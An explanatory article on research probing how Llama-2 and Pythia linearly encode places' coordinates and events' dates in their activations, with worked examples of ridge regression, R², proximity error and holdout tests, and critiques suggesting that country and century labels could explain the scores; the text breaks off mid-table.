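# How language models encode where places are and when things happened: linear representations of latitude, longitude and year

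## What does it mean to find a map or a timeline inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on a great deal of writing. In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark, two researchers at MIT, reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that when such a model processes the name of a city or a historical figure, the intermediate numbers it computes contain the place's latitude and longitude or the year the person died. A weighted sum of those numbers was enough to recover much of this information. They worked mainly with Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and plotted the recovered coordinates as a map of the world.

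The model was trained only on text, not maps, so the result may suggest that it has formed its own internal map. How strongly the evidence supports this depends on what the researchers measured and what a weighted sum can show.

### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of less common ones. It chooses where to split based on statistics, often without regard to meaning. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can enter a model as one token or as "ta" followed by "ble". The tokenizer usually splits a long or rare name into several tokens.

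The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activation (also called its hidden state). In the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries; in the largest, with 70 billion, it has 8,192. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the small model, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h_ℓ stands for the activation after layer ℓ, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

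h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately and seems to do much of the looking-up of facts. Because layers only ever add, the activation at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. This running total is the residual stream, and Gurnee and Tegmark took their measurements there.

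A name of four tokens has four residual streams, and a researcher has to choose which one to read. Several groups had observed that facts about an entity collect at the last token of its name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests this is likely because information in these models flows only from left to right. The token "Space" might begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model can't connect the name to Seattle until it reaches "Needle". *Patchscopes* (2024), which probed hidden states by having a model generate text from them, found that information about the name collects gradually, with the activation taking in more of the preceding tokens from layer to layer.

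Busigin and Pinter traced the first step of this process. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, then copied activations from runs in which the model reassembled the word into runs in which it failed. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, attention in a single early layer sends a weak signal from the first fragment to the last, where the same layer's MLP combines it with the fragment already there. Copying that attention output alone closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Their experiments cover ordinary English words that also exist as single tokens, so applying the result to "Blanche of Castile" requires some extrapolation. Still, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also describes the model as first gathering the fragments at the last token and then retrieving the concept.

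The model then retrieves attributes of the named thing. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two open models of about 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For most facts, more than one layer had to process the name before the model could answer correctly, and those layers were often not adjacent. A place's latitude is a similar kind of fact, and Gurnee and Tegmark expected the same mechanism to retrieve it.

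Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, sometimes after a short prompt, and saved the activation at the last token after every layer. For n names, this gives a table A at each layer, with n rows and one column per activation entry. About a quarter of the places in their world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe on the last token would have been reading the word "Iowa". They reordered such names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token no longer names the state, though attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to "County".

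### Fitting the probe

A probe is a much simpler model that researchers train on a language model's activations without changing the language model. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the products. One set of weights predicts latitude, another predicts longitude, and a third predicts the year.

Ridge regression is a standard way to choose the weights. Write Y for the true coordinates of the n places and W for the weights. The method looks for the W that makes

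‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The left-hand term is the total squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, and λ, a number the researcher chooses, sets how heavy the penalty is. Setting the derivative to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and so

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

A small example shows the effect of λ. Suppose three places have latitudes 60, 40 and 20, and their activations are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1. Measured from their mean of 40, the latitudes are 20, 0 and −20. Then AᵀA is 2, AᵀY is 40, and the weight is 40/(2 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 20 and the probe predicts all three latitudes exactly. With λ = 2/3, the weight drops to 15 and the predictions become 55, 40 and 25, which are in the correct order but closer to the mean.

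In a case this small, the penalty only does harm. It helps when there are thousands of overlapping entries, because many different weightings then fit the training places about equally well. Some of them use enormous weights that happen to cancel out on those places but give badly wrong predictions for others. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect refits the probe without one training place, predicts that place, repeats this for every training place, and keeps the λ with the smallest error.

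A probe should be scored on places that were not used to fit it, because a probe with 8,192 free weights per coordinate can memorise a lot. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. They gave the words random labels and fitted the probe again, so that its score could come only from memorising. Linear probes did comparatively poorly on the random labels, which counts in their favour, while more flexible probes did well. When each name occurs only once in the data, scoring on held-out names guards against memorising in much the same way, since no probe can guess a random latitude for a place it was not fitted on. This helps only if the held-out names are separate from the others, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the works of one artist on the same side of the split, and likewise all the buildings of one complex in New York.

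### Scoring the probe

The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

To illustrate the arithmetic, the errors for the three places above are 5, 0 and 5, and their squares sum to 50. The true latitudes are 20, 0 and 20 away from their mean, and the squares of those distances sum to 800. So R² = 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean, 40, scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out places.

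Predictions with a high R² can still be far off. Suppose the latitudes in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. An R² of 0.91 then leaves a typical error of 6 degrees, or roughly 670 km. A map of the world drawn with errors of that size would be recognisable, but the errors are too large for locating a town.

Spearman rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. It ranks the true values and the predictions separately, then correlates the two sets of ranks. If a probe had predicted 41, 40 and 39 for the three places, R² would be 0.10, but the Spearman correlation would be a perfect 1. A Spearman correlation much higher than R² means that the predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale.

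Gurnee and Tegmark added a measure called proximity error, the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than the place's own prediction is. If 70 out of 1,000 are closer, the proximity error is 0.07. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. They introduced the measure because an error of the same distance matters more in some regions than in others. An error of 500 km on the East Coast of the United States is longer than the trip from New York to Washington, which passes Philadelphia and Baltimore, so it confuses a city with several others. In Siberia, the same error may span almost nothing in the dataset. However, the score depends on which places the researchers included, and it cannot be converted back into a distance.

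### Why a straight line?

The choice of a weighted sum rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent a concept as a fixed direction φ in activation space. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation h onto that direction, φᵀh, gives roughly the strength of the concept, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's output accordingly. The weights of a linear probe are a candidate for φ.

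Authors differ on how much the hypothesis claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

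Lee and colleagues propose that every such claim should name its model, layer, feature and data. Their example from Othello shows why the feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game, then used linear probes to predict which squares held black stones and which held white. The probes were right 62–75% of the time. When the researchers probed for "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99% in one of the middle layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour. Latitude and longitude are also human terms, and a model might represent geography in some other coordinate system.

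At the time of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, almost all the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from yes-or-no or categorical features. A direction can represent a yes-or-no feature just by putting two groups on different sides of a threshold. To represent latitude linearly, the projection onto the direction must rise in proportion to latitude, so Cairo, at 30 degrees north, should land about halfway between Quito, on the equator, and Oslo, at 60. If the activations followed a curved path as latitude or the year increased, a linear probe would compress some ranges and stretch others. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted small nonlinear networks, and found that they performed only slightly better than the linear probes.

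### Decodable, represented, used

"Represent" is an elastic word, and the literature on these maps uses it for at least three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the latitude of held-out places well above chance. Held-out scores establish this directly, but they don't show what the probe relied on. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that scores well because the activations identify the word, and the category can be inferred from the word. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum of the activations can extract.

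The claim that the model represents latitude itself is stronger. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how a probe could predict latitude well without showing this. The activations might contain only membership features, which are yes-or-no directions such as "is in France" and "is in Japan". Ridge regression could then weight each direction by its country's latitude, such as 46 for France and 36 for Japan, and the probe would place every town near the middle of its country. R² would be high, but the latitudes would have come from the researchers' labels, and the model would encode only which country each town is in. The definition of a linear representation that Lee and colleagues propose does not exclude this case, because it requires only that some weighted sum predict the feature with a small enough error, and a weighted sum of country features may do that.

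Another claim is that the model uses the information when it produces text. Belinkov objected to much early probing work because researchers train the model and the probe separately, so a successful probe reveals a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its own predictions. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available and causally used information as well established.

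To show use, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a probe has found and deletes it from the activation:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

The model then continues from h̃, and the researchers check whether its output gets worse. They can also copy the component along w from one input to another and check whether the answer changes to match. If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, though deleting a direction may also damage other information that lies along it. If nothing changes, the result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same fact. Hochman and colleagues found at least one such route, through an alternative set of layers, for most of the facts they examined.

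## What did the first large study find at each scale?

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, three of places and three of things with dates. The places cover the world, the United States and New York City. The dates cover deaths over 3,000 years, 70 years of songs, films and books, and about a decade of newspaper headlines. In the abstract of the version presented at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, they claim to find linear representations of space and time "across multiple scales". A linear probe recovered some information about location or date for all six lists, but even with the largest model, R² ranged from 0.91 for places around the world to 0.36 for places in New York City.

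### The six lists

For the world list, the researchers searched DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, for populated places, natural features and structures such as buildings. They kept a place only if its English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 page views over 2018–2020, because they reasoned that a language model has probably read little about places few people look up. That is fewer than five views a day, so many minor places qualified. The final list has 39,585 names, including "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea".

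The United States list has 29,997 names. It combines the American structures and natural features from the world list with colleges from DBpedia and counties, cities and zip codes from a website that compiles census data. It excludes cities with fewer than 500 people, thinly populated zip codes and everything outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. When counties or cities share a name, as the country's 31 Washington Counties do, the list keeps only the largest, and only if it has twice the population of the next largest.

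The New York list has 19,838 names from the city government's open data on points of interest, such as schools, places of worship, bridges, transit stops and public housing. The researchers removed many buoys that were also in the data. A typical entry on the list is something like the Borden Avenue Bridge, which a model's training data may mention very little.

The study used 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark kept up to 350 of the most famous people from each decade, judging fame by each person's identification number in the database Wikidata, which they admit is an imperfect measure. Three hundred full decades would have produced 105,000 names, so most decades must have fallen well short of 350, and the list presumably leans towards recent centuries.

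The list of artworks contains 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, taken from DBpedia with the same page-view threshold. Titles are often generic, so each entry includes the creator, as in "Stephen King's It". Including the creator made it even more important to keep each creator's works on the same side of the train-test split.

Finally, the researchers used 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. To favour events with a definite date, they included only articles from five desks (foreign, national, politics, Washington and obituaries) that ran in the first ten pages of the print edition, and they dropped any headline with a question mark.

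The world list is skewed towards English-speaking countries because it relies on English Wikipedia, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They also noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations on the list than any other country. A probe could therefore improve its score by moving anything that looks like a station towards Britain, even with no information about the particular station. The test places come from the same list, so readers can't detect this problem from the headline scores. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), which reused the world list on other models, followed the original split and held out 20% of the names for testing.

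### Layers and model sizes

The researchers fitted a separate probe after every layer of nine models. Three were the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six were from Pythia, another family of openly available models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Scores followed much the same pattern on every list, rising smoothly through about the first half of the layers and then levelling off.

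The plateau is roughly what one would expect if the model combines the tokens of a name at the last one and then looks up facts about the thing named, since earlier work had traced that lookup to the early and middle layers. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes a similar plateau in DeBERTa-v2, where a linear probe for coordinates stopped improving at around the 12th layer. The coordinates would stay in the residual stream unless a later layer cancelled them, so the plateau doesn't show that later layers use them.

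Larger models scored higher. Llama-2 models also scored much higher than Pythia models, even though the largest Pythia model and the smallest Llama-2 model have almost the same number of parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the training data explains the gap, because Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. That is plausible, but the families differ in other ways too, and nobody varied the amount of text while keeping everything else fixed. The researchers reported their remaining results only for Llama-2.

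### The scores, and what spelling alone can predict

The table below gives the R² of linear probes on held-out names, 60% of the way through each model's layers. The last column is a baseline from the preprint *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which measures how much of a published probe score the input text alone explains. Garg broke every name into runs of two to four characters, counted them, and trained several kinds of predictor on the counts, without a language model.

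| List | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

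The baseline is a fair comparison because Garg used the same 186,669 names, in exactly the form the models received them, and the same training and test split. Garg also refitted one of the original probes, for New York with the 7-billion-parameter model, and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

Spelling predicts more than one might guess. Place names in one part of the world share endings and letter combinations, and some names on the lists state their location outright. In "Iowa's Dallas County", for example, a predictor that counts letters still sees the state. For the world list, spelling leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, and the probe on the largest model accounts for about three quarters of that:

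(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

The corresponding figure for the United States is 0.75. So at these two scales the activations contain a good deal of information that nobody could learn from the spelling of the training names. Garg treats such fractions as approximate, because a better predictor might get more out of the spelling, and perfect prediction, which the formula takes as the upper limit, may be impossible.

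Among the dated lists, the probe beats the spelling baseline by the most on artworks. Spelling alone scores only 0.16 there (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.28), and the largest model's probe closes 86% of the gap between that and a perfect score. Garg suggests that the baseline may be low because the data were split by creator, and cues from one artist's titles don't carry over to another's. Spelling predicts the period of personal names better, and the probe closes 58% of the remaining gap. For headlines, the largest model's probe closes 54% of the gap, but the smallest model's closes only 21%, because it scores 0.564 and spelling alone scores 0.45.

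### Why New York scores so low

R² measures errors relative to the spread of values in each list, so a higher score in one row of the table doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error in distance or years. If the headlines were spread evenly across ten years, their standard deviation would be about 2.9 years, and an R² of 0.746 would leave a typical error of about a year and a half. If the death dates had a standard deviation of 500 years, their higher R² of 0.835 would still leave a typical error of about 200 years.

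By the same arithmetic, the typical error for New York is 80% of the standard deviation. A predictor that gave every school and bridge the city's average position would have an error of 100%. The New York errors are bound to be much smaller in kilometres than those on the world list, but only because the city is small. Each scale needs its own test, because a probe that can distinguish New York from Chicago doesn't show whether the model can distinguish the Bronx from Brooklyn.

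Gurnee and Tegmark had expected New York to come last, because most of its entries are obscure. They name entities that a model has never learned about as a confounder for the whole study. A low score may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the places, and would be little evidence of how it would represent a city it knew well. Ambiguous names seem a less likely explanation. Many cities have a City Hall, but adding a prompt that located the place in New York barely changed the scores.

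They also point out that the largest model does best in relative terms on New York, and suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities. New York does have the largest percentage gain. From the smallest Llama-2 to the largest, its R² rose by 64%, compared with 32% for headlines, the next largest rise. But New York also started with the lowest R², which inflates its percentage gain. The largest model removed 18% of the unexplained variance for New York, the smallest share of the six datasets, compared with 25% for the world and 46% for artworks.

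The spelling baseline weakens the case further. It scores 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), well above the smallest model and statistically indistinguishable from the largest. Garg attributes this to borough names and numbers in the entries. Larger models might also score better because they make better use of these cues. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on spelling, but the New York scores give no reason to think that Llama-2 has a map of the city. The original study's holdout test is consistent with this, since probes placed the sites of a borough missing from their training data only slightly better than chance.

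Newer models' written answers also become less accurate at finer scales. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle GPS coordinates, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right country from coordinates in 96.8% of cases and the right city in 23.0%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59.4% and 1.0%. *GPSBench* also gave models a city's name and one of its coordinates, asked for the other, and concluded from the answers that the models had not memorised a geographical database. These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 probe scores, because they come from written answers and identifying a city from coordinates may be harder than the reverse. They still make it less surprising that the 2023 probes struggled with individual buildings.

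The phrase "across multiple scales" therefore reasonably describes the results for the world, the United States and the three kinds of dates, although the smallest model's results for headlines support it only weakly. It doesn't apply to places within a city.

### What happens when the prompt changes

A model reads from left to right, so it processes a place name before it reaches any question that follows. Gurnee and Tegmark reasoned that training should lead it to retrieve whatever a later question might need. If so, the coordinates should be present whether or not anyone has asked for them. They tested this by putting various texts before the names, collecting new activations each time, and comparing the probe scores with those for the names alone.

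Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the place name made little or no difference to the scores. This supports the idea that the model retrieves location by default. It also rules out the possibility that the weaker scores arose because the model had stored the locations but retrieved them only when prompted.

Other changes did lower the scores. Ten random tokens in front of each name did so by more than the researchers had expected, and they don't explain why. The random tokens might combine with the start of the name, or attention might carry irrelevant information into the name's last token and add noise to what the probe reads. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. The tokenizer probably splits capitalized names into unfamiliar fragments that the model struggles to recombine. The abstract calls the representations robust to variations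 in prompting, which is fair for sensible prompts but not for those with random tokens.

For headlines, the researchers also added a full stop at the end and probed that token instead. This was the only change that clearly improved the scores. A headline's date, unlike a name's, usually depends on several words together. In "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", for example, "Socially Distanced" points to 2020, but the last word fits any year. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the full stop holds a summary of the sentence before it.

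Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers altered activations at different points in short stories about characters' likes and dislikes. When the phrase stating the preference came right before the full stop, changing the activations at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing those at the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio rose to 1.15, so the full stop then had a larger effect than the phrase it summarised. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well one can reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activation. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions in every model it examined, including Llama models, and nouns gave the worst.

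The strength of the effect depends on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set activations to zero at every token except full stops and question marks. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could still answer questions when this was done in its later layers, but it failed when only the punctuation activations were set to zero. A Gemma model depended on punctuation much less. Punctuation alone was sufficient at a few layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer. This matters for the headline scores because a probe on the last word may underestimate what a model has computed about the date, and by different amounts in different models.

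### Does a more flexible probe do better?

Since a linear probe can only add up weighted entries, it might miss information that the model stores in some more complicated form. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by fitting a small neural network to the same activations. It computes

prediction = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the activation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle stage has 256 units, each of which can switch on for some activations and stay at zero for others. That lets the network follow bends that a weighted sum can't.

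*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a large advantage for a nonlinear probe over a linear one would suggest a nonlinear representation. The first large study found no such advantage. Across three models and six lists, the nonlinear probe had a higher R² than the linear probe in nine cases and a lower R² in the other nine. Its largest gain was 0.020, on the world list with the 13-billion-parameter model, and its largest loss was 0.097, on headlines with the smallest model.

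A network of this kind can imitate a weighted sum almost perfectly, so when it scores lower than the linear probe, the cause must be that it fitted its training names badly or too closely, not the activations. For the largest model, W₁ alone has about 2.1 million weights, and the world list supplies only about 32,000 training names. If the network overfits, the test might miss nonlinear information that the activations contain. The world list is also the only one on which the network scored higher than the linear probe with every model. With the largest model, the gain was 0.015, which is small on the scale of R² but removes about a sixth of the error that the linear probe had left.

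A more basic limit is that features recording only group membership could produce the same result. Suppose a model stores only the decade of each song, as one of seven yes-or-no labels, and a probe weights each label by the middle year of its decade. For songs spread evenly over the 70 years, the decade labels account for 48/49 of the variance, so the probe would reach an R² of 0.98. That is higher than any score in the table, even though the model stores no individual years, and a nonlinear probe could hardly improve on it. The comparison of linear and nonlinear probes therefore supports the weaker claim that the information is linearly decodable. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result strong evidence for linear representation, then add this weaker reading in a parenthesis.

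A nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one because of the quantity being predicted, even if the representation is linear. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that a linear probe could read the coordinates of points of interest from a model's activations, but a linear probe predicting the distance between two points from their combined activations reached an R² of only 0.20. Distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, so no weighted sum of the activations could give it exactly, even if they encoded both points' coordinates in perfect linear form.

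### Fewer directions

To limit how much the linear probe could memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted versions with a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first k components reduces each activation to k numbers. The method doesn't use latitudes or dates, so if the leading components predict them, location or time accounts for a good part of how the activations differ.

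As the researchers gave the probe more components, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². They took this as a sign that the model has its own coordinate system. A few components are enough to put places and events in the right order, on this reading, but the probe needs many more to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose four people died in 500 BC, AD 1000, 1800 and 1900, and their values on one component are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The values are in the same order as the dates, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the best-fitting straight line predicts 150 BC, AD 650, 1450 and 2250 (counting BC years as negative and ignoring the missing year zero). Every prediction is off by 350 years, and R² is 0.87. Adding a second component, on which the four have the values −1, 1, 1 and −1,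 with a weight of 350 corrects all four predictions. R² rises to 1, while the rank correlation stays at 1. The four people lie along an arch on a plot of the two components, even though a weighted sum gives their dates exactly. This is another reason why success with a linear probe doesn't settle the representation's shape.

However, part of the gap would appear even without any such distortion. For a well-fitted linear prediction, R² is roughly the square of the ordinary correlation between predicted and true values, whereas the Spearman correlation is not squared. If a few components gave a noisy prediction with a correlation of 0.5, R² would be about 0.25 and the Spearman correlation, for bell-shaped data, about 0.48. So with only a few components, the rank correlation would be higher than R² for any noisy signal, whether or not the model had its own coordinate system. The stronger reading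 would need a clear gap to remain when R² is compared with the square of the rank correlation.

The other part of the result, the early rise, does not depend on this argument. Gurnee and Tegmark infer from it that space and time must be among the top dozen or so principal components, out of thousands. The first several components mostly separate types of entity, such as cities from natural features, so a probe's predictions improve only once it has more than a handful. A strong leading component could still reflect membership features, because principal component analysis would pick up any sharp difference between Japanese and French towns, whatever its source.

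## Does the probe read a coordinate or add up region and period labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark, who raised the objection about membership features themselves, expect Llama-2 to have one for each country, with the directions of different countries almost perpendicular. Suppose they are exactly perpendicular and of length 1, and write v_c for the direction of country c and L_c for that country's mean latitude. A probe with the weights

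w = L₁v₁ + L₂v₂ + L₃v₃ + …

gives wᵀh = L_c for every place in country c, because v_c is the only country direction present in that place's activation h.

A probe that uses only country labels can still get a high R² for latitude. If one country has places at latitudes 60, 62 and 64, and another has places at 38, 40 and 42, the probe predicts each country's mean, 62 or 40, for every place in it. Its squared errors sum to 16, while the squared distances of the six latitudes from their overall mean of 51 sum to 742. R² is therefore 1 − 16/742 = 0.98, even though the predictions contain no information about which places are farther north within either country.

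Testing the probe on randomly held-out places doesn't expose this. A seventh place at 61 degrees in the first country would be new to the probe, but its country would not be, so the probe would again predict 62. Environmental scientists have a similar problem when they make maps from scattered measurements. According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), if the measurements come in clusters, randomly chosen test points lie much closer to the training points than most of the mapped area does, and the test often overstates the map's accuracy.

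Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated the R² that perfect country and century labels would give on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. Predicting every held-out place at its country's mean position gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting every historical figure's death at the mean year for the century gives 1.00 after rounding. The best Llama-2 probes scored 0.911 for places and 0.835 for historical figures, so a model that held only country and century labels, and got some of them wrong, could match them. A high R² on a random split therefore can't settle whether the model has coordinates. Barenholtz also found that the probes order places weakly within a country and people hardly at all within a century.

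### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with a block holdout. They left out one country at a time, fitted a new probe on all the others, and used it to predict the coordinates of places in the country they had left out. They did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

If the country features were strictly perpendicular, the probe would fail this test. With Norway left out of the training data, no training place would have any activation along Norway's direction, so the ridge penalty would set the probe's weight along that direction to zero. The probe would then predict a position near the average of the training places for every Norwegian place.

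The table gives the proximity errors for the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged over blocks. The ordinary split is the same comparison with the block's other members left in the training data.

| List | Block | Ordinary split | Block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
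| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubled for countries and rose by over half for states and boroughs. For the dated lists, it rose by 3% to 16%. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that generalisation gets worse, especially for places, but remains clearly better than random, which would score 0.5.

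However, 0.5 is too weak a baseline for testing whether the labels are perpendicular. It is the expected score for a prediction drawn at random from the predictions for other entities. A probe that always predicts the middle does better, because the middle is never very far from anything. Always predicting the middle gives a proximity error of 0.375 for dates spread evenly over a period, and about 0.3 for places spread evenly over a disc. Real places cluster on continents, so the right figure for the world list will differ, and the study doesn't report it. Still, 0.164 and 0.188 are well below 0.3, and all three dated lists are well below 0.375, which is good evidence against strictly perpendicular labels. But New York's 0.433 is worse than the score expected from always predicting the middle of the city.

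Model size made surprisingly little difference to the error on countries and states left out of the probe's training. From the smallest Llama-2 to the largest, the error for American places fell from 0.144 to 0.121 on the ordinary split, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when the state was left out. For missing countries it was 0.170 in the smallest model, 0.156 in the middle one and 0.164 in the largest. The larger models' extra information about American places seems to help the probe mainly in states it was trained on. Model size made more difference on the dated lists. For headlines from a missing year, for example, the error fell from 0.264 to 0.200.

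### Right direction, wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed the missing countries and states. It tended to get their relative positions right, judged by the angle between the true and predicted centres, but not their absolute positions. For instance, it might place a northern country in the north but far from its actual location.

They take this as another sign that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. This could happen if the model's map were distorted, for example if Europe took up more of the map than its area warrants. No single weighted sum would then convert the whole map accurately. The probe could correct the distortion country by country, using whatever distinguishes each country's activations, but it would have no correction for countries missing from its training data.

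They rightly call this only "weak evidence" for coordinates, because overlapping labels produce the same pattern. The original objection assumes that country features are almost perpendicular, but a model may benefit from arranging them differently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the networks had little room for the compressed records, they gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together. The months of the year formed a circle, although each month was only a yes-or-no feature recording whether it appeared in the passage. Texts presumably mention Norway alongside Sweden more often than alongside Peru, so a language model's labels for Norway and Sweden might overlap too.

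Suppose a model represents no latitudes, only which region and country each place is in. The average latitude of the training places is 30, and Sweden, Denmark and Finland all lie at 60. Each place in these countries has two equally strong features, one for being Nordic and one for its own country. The probe's weights on the two must add up to 30 degrees to raise the prediction from 30 to 60. Ridge regression with a very small penalty chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 22.5 for the Nordic feature and 7.5 for each country feature. Norway also lies at 60 but was not in the training data, so its country feature has no weight and the probe predicts 30 + 22.5 = 52.5. The probe correctly places Norway north of the average, but 7.5 degrees too far south.

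Leaving out a whole continent removes most of the neighbours that could help in this way. Barenholtz did this with the smallest Llama-2 and the five main continents. The median errors were 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude under a random split, but 27 and 153 degrees when the Americas were left out. Many American places lie near 90° west, so the probe presumably put them around 60° east, roughly the middle of the remaining places. Over all five continents, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so always predicting the mean would have been more accurate.

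We would expect this if the probe depended on regional labels, but the test is also severe for a model with real coordinates. To place the Americas, a probe must extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was fitted on, so a small distortion in the model's map could cause a very large error. With Asia left out of the fit, the median error was 70 degrees for longitude but only 6.5 for latitude, perhaps because other continents cover most of the same latitudes. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) describes the same dilemma in mapping. Random splits can make accuracy estimates up to 40% more optimistic than spatial splits do, but some ways of separating the test areas severely underestimate accuracy.

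Deleting the labels doesn't resolve the question either. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything a weighted sum could predict from each place's country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. But country alone accounts for about 96% of the variation in latitude, so the deletion would have removed nearly all of the variation along a latitude direction if the model had one.

### Why a missing century is easier than a missing country

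The small increases for the dated lists, which seem to be the best evidence for a real timeline, could also occur without one, because a missing century has neighbours on both sides. Someone who died in 1610 has much in common with people who died in the 1590s, and a feature such as "Renaissance" doesn't stop at the turn of a century. A probe trained on the 16th and 18th centuries can place the 17th between them without anything resembling a date.

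Barenholtz's test with longer periods supports this. It divided the historical figures into five equal-sized blocks by year of death and left out each block in turn. The median errors below are for the smallest Llama-2, whose median error under a random split was 101 years.

| Deaths left out | Median error in years |
|---|---|
| up to 1150 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 108 |
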